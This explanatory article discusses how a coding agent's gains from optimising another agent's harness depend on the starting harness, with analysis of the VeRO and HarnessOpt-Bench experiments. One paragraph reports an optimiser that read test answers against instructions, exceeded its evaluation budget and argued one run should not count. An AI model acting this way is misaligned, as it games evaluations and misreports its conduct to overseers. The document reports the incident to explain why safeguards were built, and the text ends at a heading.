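# How an LLM agent's sophistication affects what a coding agent can gain by optimising it

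## What does it mean for a coding agent to optimise another agent, and what is headroom?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools and using the results until it has an answer. The harness is everything in the program except the model's weights, including the prompts, the tools, the memory and the control code that runs the model step by step. *Self-Harness* (2026) defines the term similarly, as the scaffolding that governs how a fixed model works as an agent. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold gap in performance on one benchmark between different harnesses around the same model.

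Engineers have mostly improved harnesses by hand. They read the failures, adjust a prompt or a tool, and run the agent again. But a harness is code, so a coding agent (an LLM agent that reads, writes and runs software) can do the same job. The coding agent is the optimiser, and the agent whose harness it edits is the target agent. The model inside the target agent, called the target model, stays the same. Coding agents have raised the scores of many target agents in this way. It is less clear whether a crude target agent gains more than a well-developed one, and if so, why.

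The practice grew out of prompt optimisation. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that tunes the prompts and worked examples of a language-model program against a metric, without changing the program's structure. *GEPA* (2025) describes a later prompt optimiser that learns from written reflections on trial runs. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) widened the search to whole agents. Its "meta agent" writes new agents in code, tests them and stores them in an archive that it draws on for its next attempt. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own codebase around a frozen model. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept their first agent "intentionally lightweight" so that improvement would show clearly,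 which suggests they expected a weak start to leave more to gain. Lee and colleagues think that having a coding agent diagnose and edit whole harnesses became practical only around early 2026. Newer systems such as *HarnessFlow* (2026) add a tree search that picks which earlier harness the coding agent should edit next.

### A research agent and one edit to it

In one example from *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), the target agent answers research questions from a fixed collection of documents, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its target model. Its harness consists of a prompt, a search tool, a way to open documents and a loop of at most 32 turns. In each turn, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with a request or an answer. The harness carries out any request and adds the result to the conversation. On the last turn, it forces a final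 answer.

One of the questions describes the plot of an episode of a 1980s television series, in which the main character helps police catch a smuggler with diplomatic immunity, and the agent has to name the episode. The answer, *Illusion*, an episode of *Manimal*, appears deep in a fan blog that opens with a passage about another production. The search tool returned only the first 512 words of each document. The blog came up at least 25 times in every attempt, but the agent never opened it. In all three attempts, the agent identified the show and the plot but ran out of turns and guessed the title.

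The optimiser, Claude Opus 5 running in the Claude Code tool, changed the search function so that each result also includes the passage that best matches the query. With the new harness, the first search returned the title in all three attempts, and the agent answered correctly each time. The model had not changed, and the optimiser had never seen this question. The same version of the code also added searches with several queries at once, a rewritten prompt and a guard against running out of time. Nobody tested these changes separately, so the evidence for crediting the new search function comes from the transcripts.

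Other useful edits keep the model's work from being wasted at the end of a run. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an optimised harness for software repair that warns the model as its step limit approaches, checks once for an empty submission, and prompts it to compare function names with the repository before submitting. If the submitted change does not apply cleanly, the harness uses the sandbox's record of the agent's edits instead.

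### The optimisation loop

An optimisation run begins with a starting harness, a description of the task and a budget. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, set out the typical cycle:

1. The optimiser reads the harness code, some sample tasks and the traces of earlier runs. A trace is the full record of a run, with its tool calls, intermediate steps and output, and it often reveals why the target agent failed.
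2. It forms a guess about the cause and edits the harness. The system saves every edit as a separate version.
3. It requests an evaluation. The system runs the new version of the target agent on a set of tasks, scores the results and deducts the cost from the budget.
4. It keeps the edit or goes back to an earlier version. This is rarely a clean decision, because an edit that fixes some tasks may cause regressions, meaning failures on tasks that the agent used to solve.
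5. When the budget runs out, or when the optimiser sees nothing more to try, the best version goes forward as the final submission.

The budget is usually a number of evaluations, since these are the expensive part. In the main *VeRO* experiments, the optimiser had eight evaluations, each a full pass over a set of tasks, or 400 to 800 runs of the target agent in total. On a harder benchmark of command-line work, one pass cost about $180, while the optimiser's own model use cost about $3 for the entire run.

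*HarnessOpt-Bench* splits the tasks for the research agent above into 33 development tasks, 66 validation tasks and 66 test tasks. On the development tasks, the optimiser sees the questions, outcomes and traces. On the validation tasks, it sees only an average score, which it can use to choose between candidates. The test tasks are the held-out set, and the system runs the submitted harness on them only after the search is over. A held-out set is needed because an optimiser that tries many versions and picks the one with the best validation score will tend to pick a lucky one. Ursekar and colleagues found that in 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the submitted harness scored lower on the test tasks than the best validation score seen during the search. They add that a difference in difficulty between the two sets could also produce such a gap.

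Telling an optimiser to follow these rules is not enough to ensure that it does. In an experiment for *VeRO*, Ursekar and colleagues prompted an optimiser to stay away from the test answers and run no more than eight evaluations on the training tasks, but did not technically prevent it from breaking either rule. It printed test questions with their correct answers, ran nine training evaluations, and argued in its notes that one of the nine should not count. Their system therefore blocks access to the test set and refuses evaluations beyond the budget.

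### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on gains from harness optimisation comes from a handful of benchmarks:

- GAIA poses 466 questions for a general assistant, which Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, designed to require reasoning, web browsing and the use of tools.
- FACTS Search, one of four tests that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) combine in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, asks factual questions that the model has to answer with the help of a search tool.
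- SimpleQA consists of short factual questions with one indisputable answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, and Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut it down to a cleaner set of 1,000.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system. As *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains, each comes with its own software container and a set of automatic tests.
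- GPQA contains graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web.
- MATH is a collection of competition mathematics problems.
- TAU-Bench Retail puts the agent in the role of a shop's customer-service assistant, who has to use the shop's tools while talking to a simulated customer.

Scores on GPQA and MATH depend largely on the model's own reasoning, while the harness's tools can account for much of an agent's score on the other five benchmarks.

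### The objective and the headroom

Write M for the target model, H for a harness, x for a task and τ for the trace of one run. A scoring function r gives each run a number between 0 and 1. The score of a harness is the average over tasks and over the randomness of individual runs:

S(H) = E[ r(τ, x) ], where τ is a run of M inside H on task x.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, state the aim of harness optimisation as finding the H that maximises this average while M stays fixed. *HarnessOpt-Bench* adds two practical conditions. The harness must come from a set 𝓗 of permitted harnesses, and the evaluations must fit within a budget B. With H₀ for the starting harness, the problem becomes:

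maximise S(H) − S(H₀) over all H in 𝓗, subject to total evaluation cost ≤ B.

Subtracting S(H₀) does not change which harness scores highest, because S(H₀) is a constant. The restriction to 𝓗 matters because without it the optimiser could raise the score by calling a stronger model. The optimiser never observes S(H) directly, so it relies on noisy estimates from the development and validation tasks.

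Now let s₀ be the starting score, S(H₀), and let S* be the best score that any permitted harness reaches with the same model. The headroom is the difference:

headroom = S* − s₀.

S* depends only on what is possible under the rules, so the budget does not affect it. A small budget does not change the headroom, but it makes the headroom harder to use.

Two target agents with the same model, the same task and the same rules share one S*. If the first scores ten points higher than the second at the outset, it has exactly ten points less headroom. So the claim that a better agent has less headroom is true by subtraction, and no experiment could refute it. What an experiment can measure is how much of the headroom an optimiser captures. With s₁ for the submitted harness's score on the held-out set, the captured share is:

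c = (s₁ − s₀) / (S* − s₀).

If c, the captured share, were the same for every starting harness, headroom alone would explain why weak harnesses gain more points than strong ones. A share that falls as the starting harness gets better would mean that the remaining improvements are harder to find or easier to spoil.

Nobody knows S* for a realistic task, and Ursekar and colleagues call the search for the best possible agent intractable. We can only set limits on it. A perfect score is an upper limit, and the score of any permitted harness tried with the same model is a lower limit. On OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about enterprise documents, *HarnessOpt-Bench* reports a starting score of 0.34. An existing general-purpose harness, mini-swe-agent, scored 0.73 with the same model, and the best optimiser configuration averaged about 0.78. The headroom was therefore at least 44 points.

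On Terminal-Bench, the optimiser's result may understate the headroom. The starting harness scored 0.24 and the best optimiser configuration raised this to about 0.45, but opencode, an existing harness, scored 0.61 with the same model. The optimiser's gain suggests about 21 points of headroom, but there may have been 37 or more if the rules, which restrict candidates to Python code behind a fixed interface, would allow an equivalent of opencode. A small improvement can therefore mean either that little headroom existed or that the optimiser failed to find it.

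*VeRO* has no results from human experts working under the same rules, but describes such results as a possible upper bound. They would help, but strictly speaking, an expert's harness gives only another lower bound on S*.

### Lift and normalised gain

Since S* is unknown, experimenters report other quantities. Lift is the score after optimisation minus the score before, s₁ − s₀, in percentage points. Normalised gain divides the lift by the distance from the starting score to a perfect score:

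g = (s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀).

The two can disagree about who gained more. Take two invented agents:

| | Before | After | Lift | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 32% | 12 points | 12/80 = 0.15 |
| Agent B | 60% | 67% | 7 points | 7/40 = 0.175 |

Agent A had the larger lift, while agent B had the larger normalised gain. Lift is the better measure of how many more tasks out of a hundred the agent will solve. Normalised gain partly accounts for the fact that an agent at 60% has fewer failures left to fix.

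The allowance is only partial because Ursekar and colleagues define "headroom" as 1 − s₀, the distance to a perfect score. This equals S* − s₀ only if some permitted harness could solve every task with the given model, and often none could. If the best possible score, S*, were 75% for both invented agents, agent A would have gained 12 of 55 available points, or 22%, and agent B 7 of 15, or 47%.

There is also a built-in slope. The definitions imply that

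g = c × (S* − s₀) / (1 − s₀),

and whenever S* is below 1, the fraction on the right shrinks as s₀ rises. Imagine an optimiser that always captures exactly half of the headroom, on a task where S* is 70%. From a start of 20% it gains 25 points, a normalised gain of 0.31. From a start of 60% it gains 5 points, a normalised gain of 0.125. The optimiser did equally well in both cases, yet normalised gain fell by more than half. A decline in normalised gain from weak to strong starting harnesses is thus weaker evidence than it looks.

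Ratios make gains by weak agents look even larger. In a blog post on *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) mention a 4.3-fold increase on GAIA, where the score rose from 7% to 30%. The same 23-point gain from a starting score of 60% would be a 1.4-fold increase.

### Harness, model and starting score

An agent may seem sophisticated because its harness is well developed, its model is strong, or it scores well. These often go together, but not always.

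A more developed harness does not guarantee a higher score. The starting harnesses in *HarnessOpt-Bench* are small and deliberately untuned. On OfficeQA, the more developed harness opencode scored 0.73, more than twice the starting harness's 0.34. But on BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark that contains the *Manimal* question, opencode scored 0.43 and the starting harness scored 0.46. A higher score can also come from changing the model while the harness stays the same. In *VeRO*, the same starting harness for GPQA scored 0.52 with the small model Qwen3-4B, 0.62 with GPT-4.1 and 0.71 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

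The harness and the model affect headroom differently. Improving the harness raises s₀ but leaves S* unchanged, so headroom shrinks. A stronger model can raise both, so headroom may shrink or grow depending on which rises more. A starting score of 50% therefore doesn't determine how much headroom an agent has. An agent with a crude harness around a strong model might have 40 points to gain from there, while one with a polished harness around a weak model might have perhaps five.

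To isolate the effect of the harness, an experiment has to keep the model fixed and vary the harness the optimiser starts from. Ursekar and colleagues did this in *VeRO* with a minimal agent, Pawn, and a sophisticated one, Knight, both built on GPT-4.1 mini. *HarnessOpt-Bench* later did it with starting harnesses at several levels of strength.

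## Does a minimal agent gain more than a sophisticated one?

In the comparison Ursekar and colleagues ran for *VeRO*, the minimal agent's best gain was larger than the sophisticated agent's on all three benchmarks. On average, the minimal agent gained more on GAIA, the benchmark the optimiser worked on, but it gained less on FACTS Search and its score fell slightly on SimpleQA.

### The two agents

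Pawn and Knight use the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, but differ in almost everything around it:

| | Pawn | Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 4 | 6 |
| Web search | 3 results, no retries | 5 or more results, with retries |
| Wikipedia search | no | yes |
| Reflection tool | no | yes |
| Readable files | plain text formats | also PDF, Excel, Word and ZIP |
| Python libraries | standard library only | 12 or more packages, including pandas and numpy |
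| System prompt | 25 lines | 140 lines |
| Maximum turns | 20 | 40 |

Ursekar and colleagues designed Pawn as a "blank slate" that an optimiser could extend. They built Knight from best practices on the public GAIA leaderboard, to see whether an optimiser could still refine an agent that people had already developed. Both agents can search the web, open pages, run Python and read files. Knight also has a reflection tool, which calls a language model to assess the agent's work, and a longer prompt with instructions to reason step by step, alternate between reasoning and tool calls, and check its answers.

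They also tested four templates for the optimiser's instructions. Cookbook+Reasoning supplies a library of agent design patterns and a four-phase workflow. Minimal is about a third as long and contains little beyond the basic task. Tool-Centric focuses on how to write and describe tools. Evidence-Based lists mistakes to avoid and includes an instruction to change one thing at a time. On average, Pawn did best with Cookbook+Reasoning and Knight did best with Minimal.

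Each agent had four optimisation runs with each template, for 16 runs in total. In every run, the optimiser could evaluate its edits five times on GAIA training questions. Ursekar and colleagues then scored the edited agent on 87 other GAIA questions, 890 questions from FACTS Search and 45 from SimpleQA. Since the optimiser worked only on GAIA, the scores on FACTS Search and SimpleQA measure whether edits made for one task help on related ones.

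### The reported gains

| | GAIA | FACTS Search | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn before optimisation | 19.5% (17 of 87) | 54.7% (487 of 890) | 68.9% (31 of 45) |
| Pawn's largest lift | +11.5 | +10.5 | +13.3 |
| Knight before optimisation | 43.7% (38 of 87) | 64.7% (576 of 890) | 84.4% (38 of 45) |
| Knight's largest lift | +6.9 | +5.6 | +4.5 |

Ursekar and colleagues conclude that headroom, their term here for the largest lift in 16 runs, falls as an agent becomes more complex. They suggest that a simple agent offers more opportunities for improvement, such as adding tools and expanding what it can do.

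Pawn's three largest lifts all come from a single run with the Cookbook+Reasoning template. The optimiser added a Wikipedia search and improved the error handling. The new harness took 21.9 seconds per question on average, up from 9.0. Knight already had a Wikipedia search, so the same edit could not have helped it. This is the experiment's clearest case of a simple agent gaining from something a sophisticated agent already has.

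Knight's largest gains on the three benchmarks did not all come from the same run. The run that gained 6.9 points on GAIA gained 3.3 on FACTS Search and nothing on SimpleQA. Another run had Knight's top scores on FACTS Search and SimpleQA but gained only 3.4 points on GAIA. In that run, the optimiser added aggressive retries and several rounds of checking, which quadrupled the time per question to 108 seconds.

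### The average gains

Ursekar and colleagues published the scores of all 32 runs, so we can look beyond the best ones. The averages, spreads and error estimates below are new calculations from those scores and do not appear in the paper. On GAIA, the 16 runs for each agent changed the number of correct answers as follows:

| Template | Pawn (started at 17) | Knight (started at 38) |
|---|---|---|
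| Cookbook+Reasoning | +9, +5, +5, +10 | 0, +5, +2, +4 |
| Minimal | −2, +8, +3, +3 | +6, +3, +3, 0 |
| Tool-Centric | +7, +9, +4, 0 | +5, +3, +1, 0 |
| Evidence-Based | 0, +4, +7, +7 | +2, +2, +2, 0 |

Pawn gained more under three of the templates. Under Minimal, both agents gained 12 answers over the four runs. Averaged over all runs, Pawn gained about twice as much as Knight on GAIA, but the order reverses on the other two benchmarks:

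| | Pawn, mean lift | Knight, mean lift | Pawn runs below the starting score | Knight runs below the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | +5.7 | +2.7 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| FACTS Search | +0.5 | +2.7 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 15 |
| SimpleQA | −2.1 | +1.0 | 8 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

(One Knight run has no FACTS Search score because the evaluation crashed.)

Half of the Pawn runs therefore made the agent worse at FACTS Search, and half made it worse at SimpleQA. In each of two runs, the optimised agent got wrong 8 of the 31 SimpleQA questions that Pawn had originally got right. In one of them, the optimiser had added a complicated, multi-step verification tool. The GAIA score rose by 5.7 points, but the SimpleQA score fell by 17.8, a drop that Ursekar and colleagues attribute to needless overhead on simple factual questions. The other run used the Minimal template and lowered the score on all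 three benchmarks.

The SimpleQA average depends heavily on these two failures. Without them, Pawn's mean lift would be +0.2 points, less than one question below Knight's. The reversal on FACTS Search is more robust, with a median lift of zero for Pawn and 2.4 points for Knight. Pawn's average lift on FACTS Search was higher than Knight's under Cookbook+Reasoning (+3.2 points against +1.9) but lower under the other three templates.

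Some of Knight's advantage on FACTS Search may come from fixing errors. Before optimisation, Knight had errors on 60 of the 890 questions, against 17 for Pawn. Fixing them could raise Knight's score by up to 6.7 points, more than its largest gain on that benchmark. There are no published error counts for the optimised versions, so we cannot say how much of the gain came from this. But a complicated harness has more parts that can fail, and repairing them gives an optimiser a way to improve the score that may not exist in a simple harness.

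These calculations treat the four runs under each template as separate attempts, which matches the protocol and the version history, where each run has its own branch. However, Ursekar and colleagues discuss "early" and "later" iterations as though the order mattered. If later runs built on earlier ones, the error estimates below are too small.

### How taking the maximum rewards variance

Suppose optimisation gives two agents no lift on average, but the lift varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 8 points for one agent and 2 points for the other. With 16 runs each, the best result will be around +14 points for the more variable agent and around +3.5 for the steadier one. Someone who compared only the best results would conclude that the more variable agent had four times as much to gain.

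For normally distributed results, the size of this effect depends only on the number of draws. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected maximum of 16 draws as about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The lifts of Pawn and Knight aren't exactly normal, but the formula gets close to the reported maxima from the mean and spread alone:

| | Mean lift | Standard deviation | Expected best of 16 | Actual best |
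|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn, GAIA | +5.7 | 4.1 | +12.9 | +11.5 |
| Knight, GAIA | +2.7 | 2.2 | +6.7 | +6.9 |
| Pawn, FACTS Search | +0.5 | 4.4 | +8.3 | +10.5 |
| Knight, FACTS Search | +2.7 | 1.7 | +5.6 | +5.6 |
| Pawn, SimpleQA | −2.1 | 8.2 | +12.4 | +13.3 |
| Knight, SimpleQA | +1.0 | 1.8 | +4.2 | +4.4 |

On FACTS Search and SimpleQA, Pawn's average was lower than Knight's, so its larger maximum comes entirely from its larger spread. On GAIA, Pawn's higher average and larger spread contribute about equally to its larger maximum.

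Ursekar and colleagues also noticed the spread. They write in their blog post that simpler agents are easier to improve but harder to improve stably, and that the potential for large gains comes with a risk of large regressions. They present this as an additional finding to the larger gains. The calculation above suggests that the two findings overlap a good deal, because a large spread produces a large gain when the gain is measured from the best run.

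The spread may still be useful, because a developer can run the optimiser many times and keep the best harness. This works if the runs differ because some edits are really better than others. But if they differ because of luck in the scoring, the best run's advantage will disappear when someone measures it again, so we need to know how much of the spread is luck.

### Sampling error

A score on a limited set of questions is an estimate. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is approximately

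√( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For the scores before optimisation, this gives:

| | Questions | Worth of one question | Standard error, Pawn | Standard error, Knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 87 | 1.1 points | 4.3 points | 5.3 points |
| FACTS Search | 890 | 0.1 points | 1.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SimpleQA | 45 | 2.2 points | 6.9 points | 5.4 points |

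A lift is the difference between two such scores. If the scores came from unrelated sets of questions, the standard error of the best lift on GAIA would be 6.5 points for Pawn and 7.6 for Knight. But the agent answers the same questions before and after, and many outcomes do not change. Hu and Tang use a formula for this paired case, in which only the questions with a changed outcome add noise:

√( (q − d²) / n ),

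where d is the lift as a fraction and q is the share of questions that went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The published results do not include q for Pawn and Knight. For a rough idea, we can borrow it from another experiment by Ursekar and colleagues, in which the edited harnesses changed the outcome of between 12 and 18 of 89 command-line tasks. With a similar share on GAIA, the standard error of a single lift would be four to five points.

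Pawn's best GAIA lift, 11.5 points, is then between two and three standard errors above zero, and Knight's, 6.9 points, is about one and a half. The difference between them is 4.6 points, with a standard error of roughly six or seven, so we can't conclude from these two results that Pawn had more to gain on GAIA. Each is also the best of 16, which makes it likely to be inflated by luck.

Knight's best lift on SimpleQA is a gain of two questions. FACTS Search is much more informative because it has ten times as many questions as GAIA. Even if we treat the scores before and after optimisation as independent, the standard error of a lift on FACTS Search is about 2.3 points. Pawn's best lift there is 10.5 points, more than four times the standard error, so luck is a poor explanation for it.

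The averages over 16 runs are more reliable than the individual lifts. Judging by the spread between runs, Pawn's lead of 2.9 points in mean lift on GAIA has a standard error of about 1.2. Knight leads by 2.2 points on FACTS Search, with a standard error of about 1.2, and by 3.1 points on SimpleQA, with a standard error of about 2.1. These figures are fairly good evidence that Pawn gains more on GAIA, suggestive evidence that Knight gains more on FACTS Search, and weak evidence that Knight gains more on SimpleQA.

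However, averaging over runs does not remove errors that all the runs share. All 16 lifts for an agent are measured from the same baseline, which, judging by the published counts, probably comes from a single pass over the questions. If Pawn had answered 19 GAIA questions correctly at the start instead of 17, its mean lift would have been 3.4 points instead of 5.7, and its lead over Knight would have been 0.6 points instead of 2.9. A difference of two questions between passes would not be surprising, because the agent's answers depend on random sampling and live web searches. For *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar and colleagues later averaged both the starting and final scores over three passes.

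In *Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents*, an article on the website of the company behind *VeRO*, Siegel (2026) warns that scores vary from run to run, so a gain may be luck. He offers *VeRO*'s saved versions, limited attempts and hidden test questions as safeguards, but these don't make a score on 87 questions more precise or correct for reporting the best of 16 runs.

### Selecting on GAIA

The GAIA results have another possible bias. Ursekar and colleagues say they chose the best harness version from each run by its validation score. For GAIA, they had 50 training questions and 87 validation questions, but no separate test set. If they followed the same rule in the Pawn and Knight runs, they measured the GAIA lift on the same 87 questions they had used to choose the best version.

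Such a choice favours lucky versions. Hu and Tang measured how much this inflates the apparent gain in loops that rewrite a prompt and keep the best of four candidates if it beats the current one. With 64 selection questions, the scores on those questions overstated the gain from the first accepted rewrites by 3.2 points on average, even though no earlier decision had used the questions. Their experiments covered prompts for classification and mathematics, not agents with tools. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) provides a few numbers for harnesses.

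In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, three harnesses scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 in the evaluations that led to their acceptance. When evaluated again, they scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305, which is about 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

Such a bias would raise the GAIA lifts of both agents, but probably Pawn's more, because Pawn's results vary more and selection inflates the lift more when the candidates are further apart. Pawn's lead in mean lift on GAIA is only 2.9 points, so even a moderate difference in bias would matter. The FACTS Search results do not have this problem, because those questions were not used to choose a version.

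Results on the separate benchmarks also favour Pawn. Suppose a developer runs the optimiser 16 times on each agent, keeps each agent's harness with the highest GAIA score, and then tests it on FACTS Search and SimpleQA. Any luck on the GAIA questions should not carry over to the new ones. The chosen Pawn harness would gain 10.5 points on FACTS Search and 13.3 on SimpleQA, while the chosen Knight harness would gain 3.3 points on FACTS Search and nothing on SimpleQA.

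This does not depend on one exceptional run. The three runs with the highest GAIA scores gained an average of 6.7 points on FACTS Search for Pawn and 2.1 for Knight. Gains on GAIA and FACTS Search have a correlation of 0.53 across all of Pawn's runs and 0.08 across Knight's. With so few runs, both correlations are rough, but they suggest that a good part of the variation in Pawn's GAIA scores reflects real differences between the harnesses. The variation in Knight's may be mostly noise, or may come from edits that help only on GAIA.

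So the answer depends on how a developer uses the optimiser. A developer who can run it many times and give the winner a fresh test should expect a larger gain from the minimal agent, as Ursekar and colleagues concluded. If the developer runs it once and deploys the result, they should expect a larger gain only on the task the optimiser worked on, and they take a considerable risk of making the minimal agent worse at related tasks.

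### Gains as a share of the failures

Normalised gain partly allows for the larger number of failures that Pawn started with. For the best runs, it was:

| | Pawn, best run | Knight, best run |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 10 of 70 failures (14%) | 6 of 49 failures (12%) |
| FACTS Search | 93 of 403 failures (23%) | 50 of 314 failures (16%) |
| SimpleQA | 6 of 14 failures (43%) | 2 of 7 failures (29%) |

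On GAIA, the difference is so small that one more correct answer from Knight would have made the shares equal, at exactly one in seven. Pawn has a clearer lead on FACTS Search and SimpleQA, though the SimpleQA figures come from a handful of questions.

The average run gives a different order again. On GAIA, it removed 7% of Pawn's failures and 5% of Knight's. On FACTS Search, it removed 1% of Pawn's and about 8% of Knight's. On SimpleQA, it added failures for Pawn and removed 6% of Knight's. If sophistication made the remaining failures much harder to fix, Knight should have done clearly worse on this measure, but it did somewhat worse only on GAIA and better on FACTS Search and SimpleQA.

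### How close Pawn came to Knight

After the best of its 16 optimisation runs, Pawn answered 27 of the 87 GAIA questions correctly (31.0%). Knight, which people had designed by hand, had answered 38 (43.7%) before any optimisation. Pawn started weak and gained a lot, but it still scored well below Knight.

On the other benchmarks, the same Pawn run caught up with the original Knight. It answered 580 FACTS Search questions correctly, four more than the Knight, and 37 SimpleQA questions, one fewer. These benchmarks mostly require the agent to look up facts, and a Wikipedia search with better error handling seems to help a lot with that. GAIA questions require longer chains of steps, and some come with attached files.

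Whether Pawn could have closed the gap on GAIA depends partly on what its optimiser was allowed to change. Ursekar and colleagues prohibited changing the model and restricted access to files and test data, but otherwise let the optimiser edit prompts, tools, control flow and parameters. It could add tools, as it did with the Wikipedia search in the best Pawn run. It could also write a longer prompt or make the web search retry after a failure. The Tool-Centric template included examples of tools that call a language model, much like Knight's reflection tool. Raising the turn limit appears to have been allowed too.

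It is less clear whether the optimiser could have installed the extra Python packages, such as pandas or a PDF reader. A lockfile fixes the packages that each target agent uses, and in *VeRO*'s own version of the optimiser, the shell offers only commands for looking through files. The optimiser could have used the standard library to write a basic reader for Word and Excel documents, which are compressed XML files, but doing the same for PDFs is much harder. Pawn may therefore have faced a limit that Knight did not on GAIA questions with attached files.

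If the rules did allow everything in Knight, Pawn could in principle have matched Knight's original score, which gave it a headroom of at least 21 GAIA questions by these single-pass scores. Its best run gained 10 questions, or at most 48% of the headroom, and its average run gained about 5, or at most 24%. To do better, the optimiser only had to rebuild features that another agent already had, but with five evaluations it usually gained less than a quarter of the headroom. If Pawn could not have used the missing packages, its headroom was smaller and the share it gained was higher.

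### Other explanations for the difference

Even a perfectly measured difference in gain between Pawn and Knight would not show which part of Knight's sophistication caused it. Knight has more tools, a longer prompt, more libraries, wider file support and twice as many turns. The Wikipedia search alone may account for the difference, because Knight already has it and the optimiser can't gain by adding it, which is the most valuable edit. The higher turn limit could instead increase Knight's gain, by giving it more turns in which to use new tools. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to add Knight's features to Pawn one at a time and optimise each version.

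Knight's sophistication is also specific to GAIA, since its designers drew on that benchmark's leaderboard. This earlier work could explain why Knight gained less than Pawn on GAIA but more on FACTS Search, where its design had received less attention. If so, the gain depends more on how much work has already gone into a particular task than on the agent's overall complexity.

The experiment also doesn't separate complexity from starting score. Knight was more complicated than Pawn and started with higher scores on all three benchmarks. An agent with a long prompt and many tools that started at 20% on GAIA might have gained as much as Pawn, or more, and a simple agent that started at 44% might have gained as little as Knight.

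Both agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. A stronger model might make better use of Knight's tools without further help, or it might benefit from elaborate edits that hindered the smaller one. With only one agent at each level, the comparison also can't separate the effect of sophistication from the effects of peculiarities of Pawn or Knight. If Pawn's designers had included a Wikipedia search from the start, most people would still have called it minimal, but its best run might have looked quite different.

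A third agent, from the main *VeRO* benchmark, also used GPT-4.1 mini but initially had no tools and scored only 7% on GAIA. Averaged over the optimisers that Ursekar and colleagues tried, its best versions gained about 8 points, compared with 5.7 for the average Pawn run and 2.7 for the average Knight run. This is consistent with weaker starting harnesses gaining more, but the optimisers working on this agent had eight evaluations instead of five and used different instructions, which may explain some of the difference.

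## What happens when the optimiser starts from weaker and stronger harnesses?

The comparison of Pawn and Knight had one agent at each level, and the optimiser could evaluate its edits only five times per run. *HarnessOpt-Bench*, by Ursekar and colleagues, reports a larger experiment in which only the starting harness changed within each benchmark. Gains fell steadily as the starting harness got stronger, but weaker starting harnesses still led to lower final scores. Optimisers that began with a non-working agent produced agents that scored lower, on average, than an existing, unoptimised agent.

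### The experiment

The experiment uses GAIA, with GPT-5.4 mini as the target model, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, with Grok Build 0.1. Each benchmark has three starting harnesses.

On GAIA, they are:

- a stub, which is a minimal skeleton that does not answer questions (score 0.000)
- OpenCode, an open-source coding agent (0.475)
- a "functional" research agent that searches the web, inspects files and images, and runs shell commands (0.596).

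On Terminal-Bench, they are:

- a stub that does not solve tasks (0.000)
- a shell loop, in which the model runs one command after another up to a fixed number of steps (0.241)
- OpenCode again (0.380).

Five models served as optimisers: Kimi K3, two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra). Each worked in three coding harnesses: OpenCode, mini-swe-agent and the model developer's own tool (Claude Code, Codex or Kimi CLI). OpenCode was also one of the target agents. Each of the 15 combinations of model and coding harness had three runs from each start, for 45 runs per start and 270 in total.

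An optimiser could run the target agent on a limited number of cases, equivalent to four full passes over the development tasks and four over the validation tasks. The held-out sets contain 66 GAIA questions and 36 command-line tasks, and the system ran each submitted harness three times on every one.

### Gains and final scores

Ursekar and colleagues published the starting scores and the mean normalised gains. The lifts and final scores in this table are new calculations from those figures:

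| Benchmark | Starting harness | Starting score | Mean normalised gain | Mean lift (points) | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Stub | 0.000 | 0.310 | 31.0 | 0.31 |
| GAIA | OpenCode | 0.475 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.56 |
| GAIA | Functional agent | 0.596 | 0.023 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Terminal-Bench | Stub | 0.000 | 0.309 | 30.9 | 0.31 |
| Terminal-Bench | Shell loop | 0.241 | 0.132 | 10.0 | 0.34 |
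| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 0.380 | 0.019 | 1.2 | 0.39 |

The strongest starting harnesses gained about one point, which is hard to distinguish from no gain. All 45 runs from a starting harness are compared with the same measured starting score, and most scores of existing harnesses on these two benchmarks have standard errors of one to three points. A starting score measured one point too low would account for the whole gain. Five of the 15 combinations lowered the functional GAIA agent's score on average.

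Harnesses that started with higher scores also finished with higher scores on both benchmarks. The average agent built from a stub scored 0.31, below the unoptimised OpenCode on both GAIA (0.475) and Terminal-Bench (0.380). The best combination also scored below OpenCode, averaging 0.45 on GAIA and 0.37 on Terminal-Bench over its three runs.

Starting from a modest harness was less of a handicap than starting from a stub. When Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code optimised OpenCode and the functional agent on GAIA, both finished at about 0.67, although their starting scores were 12 points apart. On Terminal-Bench, the same model in OpenCode raised the shell loop to about 0.45, while no optimiser averaged more than 0.41 when starting from OpenCode, the stronger harness. Weaker starts therefore finished lower on average, but not with every optimiser.

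### What a gain from a stub measures

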